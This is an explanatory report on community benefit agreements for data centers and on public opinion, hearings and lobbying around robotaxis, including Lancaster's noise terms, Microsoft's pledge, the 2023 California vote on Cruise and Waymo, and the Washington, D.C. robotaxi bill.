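The noise limit is strict, though hard to enforce. The campuses may not be louder at nearby homes than the quietest hour measured there before construction, with separate limits for day and night. The Federation criticises the agreement for not giving a figure in decibels, but the baseline measurements will supply one, and in a quiet neighbourhood it could be below 55. Testing is the bigger weakness, because after the initial test when the buildings are finished, the developers must test again only if the city passes on a reasonable complaint,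 which it may do once every two years. *Data center noise lawsuits test limits of local ordinances* (Freedman, 2026) reports that residents of Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin, are already suing over a low hum from Microsoft's data center that is difficult to measure. Lancaster residents with a similar complaint might have to wait two years for a second test.

If a developer breaks the water or noise terms, it has 30 to 60 days to fix the problem before the city can ask a court to intervene. The city's summary mentions an order to stop operations as the strongest remedy. WRI recommends a fixed daily fine, which would probably be easier to use because a judge may hesitate to shut down a huge data center for a small noise violation. Residents can't enforce the agreement because it excludes claims by third parties. It binds later owners, who must take on the obligations before they buy.

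### What a payment is worth

Payments are easier to compare when a reader divides them by the number of residents and years, and then does the same with whatever the city gave up. Cedar Rapids, Iowa, had 137,710 residents in the 2020 census. According to the Federation, the developer there will pay $18 million into a community fund over the life of the project. Over 20 years, that comes to:

$18,000,000 / 137,710 / 20 = $6.54 per resident per year

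In return, the city will give back 70 percent of the property tax for 20 years, subject to limits that reduce the estimated total to $529 million:

$529,000,000 / 137,710 / 20 = $192 per resident per year

The developer gets back about $29 in tax for every dollar it pays into the fund. The project should generate up to $1 billion in property tax, which would leave $471 million after the $529 million rebate. The developer's $18 million in fund payments raises that to $489 million. That full amount is a gain for local governments if the developer would otherwise have built elsewhere, but if it would have come to Cedar Rapids anyway, they gave up $529 million in tax to get $18 million.

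The value of the deal therefore depends on the probability, p, that the developer would have come without a rebate. The city could expect p × $1 billion if it refused a rebate and gets $489 million if it grants one, so the rebate makes sense only if p is below about 49 percent. This calculation uses the highest tax estimate and ignores the cost of roads and services, a second rebate on electricity fees, and the possibility that a smaller rebate would have been enough.

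The Federation's stricter rule is that a community fund should at least equal the tax the city gives up. The fund in Cedar Rapids falls $511 million short. The rule counts every dollar of tax relief as a loss, which is correct only if p is 1.

In Lancaster, which had 58,039 residents in 2020, the full $20 million comes to about $17 per resident per year over 20 years, and no tax relief offsets it. The average slightly understates the deal's value because the money arrives early.

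The government that receives a company's gift may not be the one that grants the tax relief. OpenAI, Oracle and other companies donated $10 million for a recreation center with a lazy river in the city of Saline, Michigan, as Hoplamazian reports. But the data center is in Saline Township, a separate government, which received a request for a $147 million tax break. The township approved about a ninth of that amount, or roughly $16 million, according to Gardner (2026) in *Massive data center wins local tax break*.

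### Microsoft's pledge and others like it

In January 2026, Microsoft made five promises to the places where it builds data centers (*Building Community-First AI Infrastructure*, 2026). It promised to pay enough for electricity that its data centers don't raise residents' bills, to replenish more water than it uses, and to create jobs for local people. It also promised to pay its full share of local property tax without asking for reductions, and to fund AI training and nonprofits.

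The pledge has gaps compared with Lancaster's contract. Local governments can't enforce it in court. Microsoft didn't say how much it would spend, according to GeekWire. Analysts at the investment research firm Capstone considered the pledge largely a messaging effort and saw no significant departure from existing industry practice, The Gazette reported. The environmental group Stand.earth (2026) compared it to a "just trust us" sales pitch to communities.

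Some of the promises are easy to check, though, and Microsoft has acted on its promise about property tax. In August it was working to cancel tax breaks for data centers near Atlanta (Hansen, 2026, *Microsoft works to unwind tax breaks for its metro Atlanta data centers*). Two of the tax breaks had been worth an estimated $14.6 million and $17.1 million over ten years. Both were partly used up, so the gain to local governments is probably several million dollars.

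In September Microsoft also gave up an incentive worth up to $5 million a year in Mount Pleasant, the village where residents are suing over the hum. About $4.9 million a year will go back to the village, according to *Microsoft Foregoes Data Center Incentive*, a village government statement published by Urban Milwaukee. That is about $177 a year for each of the village's 27,732 residents, as counted in 2020. It is also about 27 times as much per resident as the contractual fund in Cedar Rapids provides, although nobody can enforce Microsoft's pledge. However, the village is only getting back its own tax revenue, and all its taxpayers share the money while the noise affects the people who live nearby.

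The change is more permanent in Georgia than in Mount Pleasant. In Georgia, Microsoft and the local authorities are unwinding the agreements, so Microsoft would need a new approval to get its tax breaks back. In Mount Pleasant, Microsoft is redirecting an incentive that the 2023 agreement still provides. The village could protect itself with a written amendment that ends Microsoft's right to the money.

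The pledge applies only to data centers that Microsoft builds, owns and operates, but the company also leases a great deal of space around Atlanta. It covers local property tax but not state sales tax. Georgia exempts data center equipment from sales tax, at a cost of billions of dollars a year across the industry. Bridget Thorne, a Fulton County commissioner, said Microsoft had told officials that the state incentives were good enough.

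Other companies have followed, according to ABC News' *Facing pushback on data centers, tech giants are promising hosts more money* (2026). Meta and Amazon each promised $1 billion for host communities in the coming years, and Google said its local programmes would reach $1 billion by the end of 2027. Google also promised to pay full property tax on the buildings and land of all its new campuses. Many states tax computer equipment separately, and relief from that tax can be the valuable concession. Festus and Warrenton both tax the land and buildings in full but give relief on the equipment. Officials who are promised "full real property taxes" should therefore also ask how the servers will be taxed.

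Faith groups in Indiana asked Microsoft for a binding commitment to put 1 percent of its data center costs into a community fund, but months later they had received no reply, according to Barrientos in *Microsoft Silent After Church Groups Seek 1% of Data Center Costs*. CoreWeave plans to invest more than $6 billion in Lancaster, according to Cox in *CoreWeave to Invest $6B for AI-Based Data Center in Lancaster, Pennsylvania*, and Lancaster's fund is about a third of 1 percent of that amount. The Indiana groups therefore asked for about three times Lancaster's rate, though they may have defined costs differently.

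### The developers' case

Developers who spend a great deal of money on a project want certainty that the council won't change the rules partway through. Frederick County agreed to leave its zoning rules unchanged during construction, and in return the developer will contribute more than $110 million to community projects. If the county restricts the development anyway, it breaches the contract and the developer's deadlines are suspended. Residents lose some power to change their minds, but they get a noise limit below the legal maximum and a large cut in the project's drinking water allocation once a reclaimed water system is ready.

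Delay also loses companies money. Suppose a $6 billion data center earns 10 percent of its cost each year. Every month of delay puts off $50 million of income, so a $20 million payment equals about 12 days' income. Local opposition stalled $130 billion of American projects in three months, according to Bloomberg figures in The Next Web's *Big Tech is on a charm offensive*. Microsoft has listed community opposition among its operational risks, and in Indiana alone more than a dozen projects lost rezoning petitions, the Associated Press reported in Fortune (2026). A company can have a sound commercial reason to treat its neighbors well, and an agreement can give them protections the law doesn't. Spotlight PA (2026) quotes the view that such agreements fill a gap left by federal and state legislation.

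Cities can also gain real tax revenue. Microsoft reports that property tax revenue in the county around Quincy, Washington, where it has built more than 20 data centers, rose from about $60 million to more than $180 million in two decades. The share of Quincy's residents in poverty fell from 29.4 percent in 2013 to 13.1 percent in 2023. Inflation accounts for part of the rise in revenue, and poverty fell nationally over the same decade, so Microsoft can't take credit for all of either change. But Quincy also got a new medical center and a renovated high school.

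In The Dalles, Oregon, officials said that data center revenue helped hold a 2025 increase in water rates to 7 percent instead of 35 percent, according to Issues in Science and Technology (2026). If the officials' 35 percent estimate is right, a household with a $50 monthly bill would pay $53.50 instead of $67.50, saving $168 a year. The city had also required the developers to pay for upgrades to the water system.

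### The critics' case

The Dalles also shows why critics object to secrecy. Water quantities in the agreements there were blacked out as trade secrets, so residents could see the effect on their rates but not how much water the data centers were entitled to. In Virginia, 25 of the 31 localities with data centers have signed non-disclosure agreements, according to WRI, and residents sometimes hear about a project only a few weeks before its approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development* cites figures from the watchdog Good Jobs First showing that only 11 of the 36 states with subsidy programmes for data centers disclose which companies benefit.

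By October 2026, Amazon, Microsoft and Google had said they had stopped requiring officials to sign non-disclosure agreements, and Meta was reviewing its practice. The new policies don't automatically open existing contracts to the public. In DeKalb, the developer can review a public records request and redact documents before the city releases them. Local governments can still inform the public while bound by a non-disclosure agreement, as Pima County did when it published answers to common questions about noise, traffic, tax and wastewater.

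Critics also complain that the people who sign don't represent those who will live with the project. The local group Lancaster Stands Up said the city had excluded the public from the negotiations and hidden the details until the last minute. Lancaster's elected council voted on the agreement, which gives it more democratic backing than a private deal with a few selected nonprofits. But when the contract is finished before the vote, residents can object but have little chance to change the terms. WRI suggests adding an elected community board as a third party to the negotiations and making the developer pay for the lawyers and engineers that residents and small cities can't afford.

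The contracts give good support to the complaint about weak remedies, although most of the consequences are still to come. Several people told the Federation that they knew of no data center that had closed, so nobody knows how the terms for dismantling one would work in practice. St. Louis's penalty for low tax revenue is one of the stronger terms, but it still leaves the city to bear 85 percent of any shortfall.

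### Bargaining before approval

Local governments have become much less willing to accept a developer's first offer. The Federation tracked a sample of 42 local measures on data centers, of which 33 date from 2026 and six from 2025. Fourteen were moratoria, which pause new projects while officials write rules. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, 66 percent of voters backed a measure that gives them a say before the city offers a data center developer any tax incentive. Gerber (2026) reports that several Indiana cities have turned against local tax breaks for data centers.

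It is still uncertain whether this loses them projects. One official told the Federation that "incentives are necessary for data centers", whereas Thorne regards Microsoft's decision to give up its tax breaks as proof that companies will come to Georgia anyway. Microsoft's decision is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that has already built can't easily leave, and the state's sales tax exemption remained in place. A Google data center in Minnesota is a better test because it still needed approval, and in that case a tax break wasn't necessary. After protests twice delayed the council vote, Google reduced the size of the project, withdrew its request for an $80 million tax break and won approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google data center wins approval in Minnesota after protests delay council vote*.

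Lawrence (2026) reports in *Cities have leverage over data center developers, experts say* that speakers at a National League of Cities summit recommended using zoning changes and enforceable operating agreements to get more from developers. NJEDA's *General Guidance*, New Jersey's official advice, recommends that municipalities study the effects on their infrastructure and consult residents before finalising terms. A city like Lancaster, where zoning already allows data centers, can do little of this once a developer has bought the land. The Federation also recommends that cities grant no tax relief without a right to renegotiate after five years, because neither side can predict what a data center will be worth, or how many people it will employ, in 20 years.

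## What do public hearings and polls show about public opinion?

Before a council or state commission approves a robotaxi service or a data center, it usually holds a public hearing. The people who attend are rarely typical of the public. *Who Participates in Local Government?* (Einstein, Palmer and Glick, 2019) matched the minutes of planning and zoning meetings in 97 Massachusetts cities and towns with voter and property records. The people who commented on housing projects were older than other voters and more likely to be men, homeowners and longtime residents. About 63 percent of them opposed new housing and 15 percent supported it.

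Speaking at a hearing can take hours, so hearings mostly attract people with strong views. The September 2023 figures in GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025), from a San Francisco advocacy group that favours robotaxis, suggest how much this can matter. Overall, 44 percent of respondents supported driverless passenger services in the city and 51 percent opposed them. But 35 percent were strongly opposed and only 19 percent strongly in favour. If only people with strong views had gone to a hearing, all at the same rate, the share of opponents would have been:

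35 / (35 + 19) = 65 percent

Organised turnout can distort the count further. Suppose 100 people with strong views come on their own initiative, 65 against and 35 in favour, and the company brings another 60 supporters from among its employees, customers and partner organisations. The hearing now has 95 supporters and 65 opponents, though nobody has changed their mind. A union that opposes the company can do the same by sending its members.

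### The California hearing of August 2023

On 10 August 2023 the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services in the state, heard six and a half hours of public comment on Waymo and Cruise. At one minute each, at most 390 people could have spoken, or about one in 2,200 San Franciscans. A meeting on robotaxis and emergency services three days earlier began at 1 p.m. on a Monday and took public comments only in person, which suited few people with ordinary jobs. The index of the commission's *Reporters' Transcript* (2023) lists 20 members of the public, who spoke near the end of the 206-page record.

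Waymo and Cruise could already offer free driverless rides in San Francisco at any hour, and the vote was on whether they could charge fares, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to Collect Fares* (2023). A Cruise vice president had reminded the commissioners that they weren't voting on the number of cars. Speakers argued about expansion anyway, with some reason, because fares could help pay for more cars. Cruise's chief executive had said the city could handle several thousand.

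Mission Local (2023) reported that supporters in yellow shirts packed the auditorium. The shirts came from Safer Roads for All, a campaign by Waymo and its partners (Local News Matters, 2023). Blind speakers described harassment on public transport and an Uber driver who refused to take a service dog. Groups for disabled and older people had signed an open letter of support that also asked for a wheelchair-accessible robotaxi. An electricians' union local and a janitors' union local also backed the companies. Both had signed labour agreements with Cruise, which said it would employ dozens of workers to build and staff its charging facilities.

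Many more unions opposed the expansion, including the Teamsters and the California Labor Federation. The janitors' local belongs to the Service Employees International Union, but another local of that union spoke against the companies. This split probably has more to do with expected job gains and losses than with opinions about the technology. Taxi drivers also protested to protect their livelihoods, and some disabled people feared they couldn't get help in a car with no driver.

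San Francisco's whole Board of Supervisors also opposed the expansion, but the city had no vote on it. The fire department had logged 55 incidents in which driverless cars got in the way of its crews or equipment, though news reports disagree about whether these happened over six months or 18. The city's transport agency had counted 600 incidents of all kinds, such as unexpected stops, since June 2022.

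The commission approved both companies by 3 votes to 1, with one commissioner absent. Genevieve Shiroma voted no because she first wanted to know how the companies would keep their cars away from emergency scenes. John Reynolds, who voted in favour, had been a lawyer for Cruise from 2019 to 2021. Kloczko (2023), writing for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, had asked him to step aside. Reynolds had done so for his first year on the commission, which was all the law required. After the vote, the city asked the commission to suspend its decision.

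Public opinion looked mixed at the hearing but hostile in the written comments. Hundreds of Californians sent comments, and the vast majority were opposed, according to Connecticut Public's *California allows robo-taxis to expand and emergency responders aren't happy*. Many quoted the fire chief's remark that the cars were "not ready for prime time", so the comments weren't all independent judgments. GrowSF's poll a month later is a better guide than the hearing or the comments. It found 51 percent against and 44 percent in favour.

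### What Cruise's crash revealed about the earlier support

A week after the vote, Cruise had two widely reported accidents, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles made it halve its San Francisco fleet. On 2 October, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

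The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It said that the cars weren't safe for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information by first showing officials a video that ended before the dragging. Cruise said it had shown them the whole video. Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country, and in 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation.

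Hardly any of the support in August had depended on whether Cruise was a careful company. The blind speakers' accounts of their experiences with human drivers were still true after the crash, and the two union locals had given good evidence that Cruise would create jobs for their members. Neither group could have known how the software would respond to a person under the car, or how honestly the company would report the crash.

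Cruise told the commission that its cars had 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in comparable conditions. But the cars had driven only about 3 million miles. About 1.3 people die per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so that was too little driving to establish much about fatal crashes.

The same campaigners supported Waymo on the same day, and Waymo kept its permit and later expanded. A regulator can't use support to tell a careful company from a careless one if both would have received it. The opponents' warnings were only a little more useful, since they were mainly about blocked streets and fire engines. The most useful warning came from Consumer Watchdog, which complained that companies didn't have to report many incidents and that the public was getting incomplete information.

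### What recent polls find

A good poll avoids the turnout problem because the pollster chooses whom to ask, but the answers still depend heavily on the question. Liaison Strategies, a polling firm, asked 1,000 Toronto residents about Waymo in November 2026. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 64 percent supported tests with a human driver in the car, but only 36 percent supported paid rides without one. Asked what should happen next, 30 percent chose a driverless trial in selected areas and 11 percent chose a permanent paid service. Waymo and a taxi union could both truthfully cite this poll to the council, Waymo to show that almost two-thirds of residents support its tests and the union to show that most oppose driverless rides.

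Outside San Francisco, recent polls generally find more opposition than support. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) covers the United States, and the Greater London Authority's *Autonomous Vehicles Polling* (2026) covers London. City & State's *Poll* (2026) reports on New York, where driverless taxis are still illegal. Axios' *Poll* (2026) reports on Denver, where Waymo was preparing to open. The Teamsters paid for a poll in Illinois, according to Capitol Fax's *ABATE, Teamsters release polls on driverless taxis* (2026).

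| Place and date | Pollster or sponsor, and sample | Question | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, May 2026 | YouGov, 1,112 adult citizens | Allow driverless taxis in your city or town? | 31% support, 51% oppose | YouGov |
| London, June 2026 | YouGov for the Greater London Authority, 1,053 adults | In principle, support or oppose robotaxis in London? | 29% support, 42% oppose | Greater London Authority |
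| Toronto, November 2026 | Liaison Strategies, 1,000 residents | Allow paid rides with no human driver? | 36% support, 51% oppose | Wilson |
| New York City, January 2026 | Electric Vehicle Intelligence Report, 500 residents | Should self-driving taxis be legal? | 34% legal, 45% illegal | City & State |
| Illinois, January 2026 | Teamsters, 600 likely voters | Allow any driverless vehicles on the road? | Almost two-thirds oppose | Capitol Fax |
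| Denver, August 2026 | Colorado Polling Institute, 400 likely voters | Are you likely to ride in one? | 32% likely, 58% unlikely, 10% already have | Axios |
| San Francisco, July 2025 | FM3 for GrowSF, 802 voters | Allow driverless vehicles to operate and carry passengers? | 67% support, 29% oppose | GrowSF |

Many people worry about safety, including in cities where robotaxis already run. In Los Angeles County, only 9 percent of 1,280 residents rated robotaxis as safe from accidents, according to the USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026). The figure for Uber and Lyft was 12 percent, and the difference isn't statistically significant. Women were more likely to feel safe from crime or harassment in a driverless car (21 percent) than with a ride-hailing driver (13 percent).

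These opinions can differ considerably from the crash record. In YouGov's poll, 7 percent thought riding in a driverless car was safer than riding in one driven by an average person, and 65 percent thought it was less safe. Yet Axios reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. Officials can use polls to learn what residents will accept, but not to determine whether the cars are safe.

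### Do people change their minds after a ride?

People who have ridden in a driverless car are much more comfortable with riding in one than people who haven't. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults. Among those who had ridden in one, 40 percent would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 percent of everyone else. *America meets the self-driving car* (Batur and Pendyala, 2026) reports a similar gap in a survey of 8,567 adults that used a looser definition of comfort. In that survey, 72 percent of riders felt comfortable riding alone, compared with 21 percent of non-riders.

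Pew's figures don't establish that riding in a driverless car makes people more comfortable with the technology, though companies like to conclude that it does. Out of 1,000 adults, 50 have ridden in one, and 20 of those are comfortable. Of the 950 who haven't, about 48 are comfortable. Riders therefore make up 29 percent of comfortable people (20 of 68) and 3 percent of everyone else (30 of 932). The whole gap would appear even if rides changed nobody's mind, provided comfortable people were nine times as likely to try a driverless car. This is plausible, since few nervous people would pay for a ride. Riders also tend to be younger, richer and better educated.

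Comparing places reduces this problem, because people seldom choose a city for its robotaxis. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that, in a survey of more than 3,000 Americans, 52 percent of those in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, compared with 34 percent elsewhere. However, Waymo may choose cities where it expects to be welcome.

Riding also doesn't make people want less oversight. Three in four respondents to Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport, and riders were just as likely to want this as non-riders. In YouGov's poll, 71 percent wanted more regulation of driverless cars and 6 percent wanted less. A company therefore can't use its riders' satisfaction as evidence that the public supports state preemption. Americans' impression of Waymo even worsened in 2026 while more of them considered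 using it, according to YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026).

### San Francisco, 2023 to 2026

San Francisco provides better evidence that people get used to robotaxis, because GrowSF polled the city twice. Support for them rose from 44 percent in September 2023 to 67 percent in July 2025, and strong opposition fell from 35 to 16 percent. The 2025 poll's margin of error was 3.5 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain the change.

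Opinion didn't shift the same way nationwide. *Trends in U.S. Drivers’ Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that American drivers' comfort with fully automated robotaxis fell over those years. San Franciscans therefore probably changed their minds for local reasons. The obvious explanation is that they had seen Waymo's cars every day for two years, but Cruise's departure may also have helped. In 2023, residents were judging both companies, and Cruise was about to lose its permit. GrowSF's *Everybody loves Waymo* (2025) attributes some of the earlier doubts to incidents "particularly with Cruise."

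GrowSF's title is an exaggeration, since 29 percent were still opposed, but its question was neutral and it published the full wording. When it asked supporters to explain their views in their own words, the most common answers were that the cars are safer than human drivers (30 percent), dependable (18 percent) and safer than ride-hailing (16 percent). Gifts to community groups were not among the top answers. Partnerships may have helped Waymo with officials, but nothing in GrowSF's results suggests they persuaded many voters.

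In 2026 the San Francisco Chronicle polled 1,077 registered voters, and 42 percent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 percent reacted negatively and 39 percent had mixed feelings, according to the trade magazine Mass Transit. The difference from the 67 percent support in GrowSF's poll isn't evidence that support fell, because the Chronicle offered a middle answer and GrowSF asked people to support or oppose. Many of the 39 percent might have told GrowSF that they were somewhat in favour. Self-described progressives were the most sceptical group, with 25 percent positive and 30 percent negative.

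### Does offering benefits make people more willing?

A discount attracts some passengers. When the Toronto pollsters offered a choice between two $20 rides, 15 percent of respondents chose Waymo over a car with a driver. With Waymo $5 cheaper, 27 percent chose it, though nearly 60 percent still wanted the driver. Unlike passengers, who can take another car, residents near a new facility have to live with it whether or not they like the payment, and offering them money can backfire.

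The best-known example comes from Wolfenschiessen, a Swiss village that the authorities were considering as a site for nuclear waste. In 1993 the economists Frey and Oberholzer-Gee surveyed about 300 residents and published the results in *The Cost of Price Incentives* (1997). They found that 51 percent would accept the repository. The interviewers then asked the same people to suppose that parliament would also pay every resident a yearly sum, which ranged from about $2,200 to $6,500. Acceptance fell to 25 percent and was no higher for larger sums than for smaller ones.

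Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that payment weakened people's sense of civic duty, an effect they call crowding out. Suppose a resident rates the harm from the repository at 5 and the duty to accept it at 6, and so agrees. If an offer of payment worth 3 makes the resident see the matter as a sale, and the sense of duty drops to 1, duty and payment total only 4, which is less than the harm, so the resident refuses. Another possible explanation is that the offer made people think the site was more dangerous, but few respondents said so when asked.

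This result came from one village's answers to a hypothetical question about an unusually frightening facility. The village's voters backed the project after a package of payments was negotiated, but the canton rejected it in 1995. Other work suggests that the type of facility matters. Kunreuther and Easterling found in 1990 that offering Nevadans tax rebates of up to $5,000 a year did not clearly raise support for a nuclear waste site there. In 2001 Jenkins-Smith and Kunreuther found that benefits worked better for a prison or a landfill than for nuclear waste. A data center is more like a landfill, so the Swiss result shows a risk for developers but doesn't predict how residents will respond.

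Wind farms are a closer comparison, because developers often pay into a fund for the neighbouring community. In *Good Neighbours, Public Relations and Bribes* (2010), Cass, Walker and Devine-Wright found that people in Britain variously described these funds as neighbourly, as public relations and as bribes. Walker, Russel and Kurz tested one way to avoid the impression of bribery in *Community Benefits or Community Bribes?* (2017), an experiment within a postal survey. Residents were more supportive of a wind farm when they read that policy required the payments than when they read that the payments were up to the developer.

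This result makes sense because residents can accept money that every developer must pay without feeling that someone is buying their consent. California's ten-cent ride-hailing fee for accessible service works this way and is unlikely to be seen as a bribe. A payment is much easier to see as a bribe when a company chooses the amount and offers it shortly before a vote, or when it has no connection to the harm. The Japan Times (2023) reported that in August 2023, when robotaxis were blocking San Francisco's streets, a concert audience booed as the emcee thanked Waymo for its sponsorship.

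Payments probably seem fairest when the company has first reduced the harm as far as it can and the money goes to the people still affected. Residents who hear a data center's hum at night have little reason to feel compensated by a recreation center across town. A council can help by publishing a standard payment scale before any developer applies, and by settling noise and water limits before anyone discusses the fund.

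### How to read a hearing or a poll that a company cites

Officials can learn a lot from a hearing if they treat it as a source of facts and arguments rather than a vote. They can ask speakers who organised their attendance and whether their group has any agreement with a company or union, since funding makes an endorsement weaker evidence of what members think. With a poll, the following checks take a few minutes once the sponsor has provided the questionnaire:

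1. Compare the question with the decision. In 2023 the Teamsters publicised a poll in which 73 percent of California voters wanted human operators in self-driving vehicles, but the Teamsters' *California Voters AB316 Survey Summary Memo* (2023) concerns only vehicles over 10,000 pounds. Robotaxis weigh far less.
2. Check who paid, and when they released the results. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, published a Washington, D.C., poll shortly after a council meeting on driverless cars. Chamber of Progress' *New Survey* (2024) highlights the 76 percent who agreed that the cars would benefit people who commute at unusual times. Someone can agree with that and still oppose the cars.
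3. Find out how the pollster chose the respondents. Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) collects stories from readers who responded to an invitation. They may be good stories, but nobody should turn them into percentages.
4. Work out the margin of error. For a random sample of n people it is at most about 1/√n, so 400 Denver voters give roughly 5 points either way. It is larger for subgroups such as disabled residents or people who have ridden in a robotaxi.
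5. Keep riding, permission and regulation apart. A headline can easily blur them. FOX 4's *Poll* (2026) announces that Texans support autonomous vehicles, but only 22 to 36 percent of respondents in three cities considered them safe, and at least 80 percent wanted companies to report every collision.
6. Look at the undecided and the middle answers. In London, 29 percent support and 42 percent opposition leave more than a quarter of residents whom neither side can claim.
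7. Accept a trend only if the wording and the type of sample stayed the same, and look for something else that changed in between, such as Cruise's departure.
8. Find a poll by someone with no stake in the decision, or failing that, one paid for by the other side. If a company's poll and a union's poll agree on something, it is probably true.

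## Did partnerships change what governments decided?

A company that finds partners and then wins a vote might have won without them. To credit the partnership, a researcher has to estimate what the government would have decided without it, and the best guide is a similar place where the company had no partners. The order of events matters too, since a gift made in June can't have caused a council member to introduce a bill in May. The researcher also has to consider other possible causes, such as professional lobbying, strong unions, a recent accident, or a state law that takes the decision away from the city.

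Simply counting wins and losses can mislead, because companies choose where to look for partners. Suppose a robotaxi company applies to 20 cities. Ten are easy and approve it 90 percent of the time, with or without partners. The other ten are hard, and approve it 20 percent of the time without partners and 40 percent of the time with them. The company puts its effort where it expects a fight, so it has partners in eight hard cities and two easy ones. On average, the results are:

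With partners: 8 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.9 = 5 approvals in 10 cities

Without partners: 2 × 0.2 + 8 × 0.9 = 7.6 approvals in 10 cities

Partners double the company's chances in every hard city, but the totals make them look harmful because the company seeks partners where its chances are low. If it sought them in cities that already liked it, the totals would overstate their benefit.

### Waymo's campaign in Washington, D.C.

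The District of Columbia has one of the best-documented robotaxi disputes, and Waymo tried many tactics there. It began driving test cars in the city in 2024, with a person behind the wheel. In 2025 it asked residents to help it win new rules, in an appeal that PoPville reproduced in *Bring Waymo to DC in 2026*. People could use the same sign-up to volunteer as advocates and to receive promotional offers.

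The first obstacle was the city's own delay. A 2020 law gave DC's transport department until fall 2022 to study how driverless cars could operate safely, but the department still hadn't finished in early 2026. In *What's blocking Waymo in DC and how can we fix it?*, Masley called the missing study the main political obstacle because Charles Allen, the chair of the council's transportation committee, wouldn't hold hearings on a bill without it.

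Waymo responded by hiring more lobbyists. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it was paying $10,000 a month to a firm started by a former council member and another $10,000 a month to a lobbyist at the law firm Holland & Knight. Those two retainers would come to $240,000 over a full year. Eight current or former Waymo officials were also on the company's lobbying roster.

In May, Allen and two colleagues introduced a bill to legalise robotaxis, although the study still wasn't finished. The timing suggests lobbying influenced them more than community work did, because the lobbying had begun by February and Waymo's best-documented community event didn't take place until 30 June. Allen may also have wanted to set the terms himself, since another council member had already proposed a legalisation bill.

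Allen's terms were tough. In *Hearing on D.C. Autonomous Vehicle Bill Highlights Benefits and Concerns*, Fischer and Reinstein (2026), who both work for Holland & Knight, list a $1 million application fee, a $5 million permit fee, a limit of 200 vehicles, a tax of 15 cents a mile and a ban on paid rides until 2028.

### Did Waymo pay the Washington Informer?

On 15 June the Washington Informer, a free weekly newspaper that covers the city's Black community, published *Navigating the Future* (2026) under Waymo's byline. The article promoted a public conversation that the company and the newspaper were holding together. At the event, the newspaper's publisher, Denise Rolark Barnes, moderated a discussion between a Waymo executive and Anwar Saleem, who runs the neighbourhood group H Street Main Street and provides summer jobs for young people. Saleem said Waymo could create jobs "from the ground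 up" and serve neighbourhoods that human drivers avoid. Allen also spoke at the event, which took place 13 days before his committee's hearing on the bill.

Some evidence suggests a commercial arrangement between Waymo and the Washington Informer, but it does not prove that any payment was made. The newspaper's *2025 Media Kit* (2025) offers advertisers "branded content partnership opportunities", sponsored interviews for $1,000, and sponsorship of a video show for $5,000, which includes a say in the choice of guests. The contact for the Waymo event was the newspaper's advertising manager, but the same manager is also the contact for its other events. Neither Waymo's article nor the newspaper's account of the evening mentions a payment. Either side could settle the question by publishing the terms.

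Readers could easily have mistaken Waymo's article for the newspaper's own journalism. The Washington Informer lists it beside its own stories on a page where the newspaper promises "original reporting" and local perspectives. The page also describes Allen's bill as Waymo's, although the company objected to parts of it. The newspaper did publish criticism, quoting a pedestrian safety advocate who doubted that the cars would reliably detect darker-skinned people at night and in rain. It reported no payment to Saleem's group.

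If the newspaper had charged $5,000 for the partnership, that would equal about what Waymo pays in a week for its two lobbying retainers. Waymo doesn't publish what it spends on community groups in the city, so outsiders can't compare that total with its lobbying spending.

### Why the D.C. bill failed

The hearing on 13 July lasted about ten hours. The companies objected to the vehicle limit, the delay before paid rides and the mileage tax, and business and community groups wanted to change the same three provisions. The groups may have coordinated with the companies, but these were also the most obvious burdens in the bill, so the groups could have chosen them independently. *Testimony on Washington DCs Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act*, from the think tank IFP, argued that the city should tax all types of vehicle equally. It cited an estimate that even 2,400 robotaxis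 would be less than 0.5 percent of the cars in the District at midday.

Some support came from groups with different priorities from Waymo's. The Coalition for Smarter Growth, which promotes walking, cycling and public transport, backed Allen's bill in *Support for the B26-0684* (2026). Several blind people also testified in favour. In its *July 2026 Written Testimony on DC Autonomous Vehicle Law* (2026), the American Foundation for the Blind urged the council to encourage robotaxis, but also to require a growing number of wheelchair-accessible vehicles. The foundation says about 17,000 District residents have a vision disability. Opponents could cite the District's roughly 35,000 gig workers, whose earnings might suffer.

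Drivers told the council that they feared lower fares and the loss of their jobs, Axios' *D.C. holds first hearing on legalizing Waymo and robotaxis* (2026) reported. Waymo promised to build two service centers and hire hundreds of people. The bill also offered drivers some compensation, because the mileage tax would pay for both public transport and help for those who lost work. Suppose one company ran 200 cars for 150 miles a day each. It would owe:

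200 × 150 × $0.15 × 365 = $1,642,500 a year

If half of that went to drivers, each of the 35,000 gig workers would get about $23. The money would go further if it went only to the small number of drivers put out of work by a fleet of 200 cars. But if each robotaxi replaced two drivers, those 400 people would get about $2,050 a year each, which is little for someone who has lost a living. The 200-vehicle limit protected drivers better than the fund did, and Waymo wanted to avoid a limit that would restrict its service. Axios' *Waymo expects D.C. robotaxi talks to continue this summer* (2026) speculates that the unions were holding out for a better deal, and on these figures they had good reason to do so.

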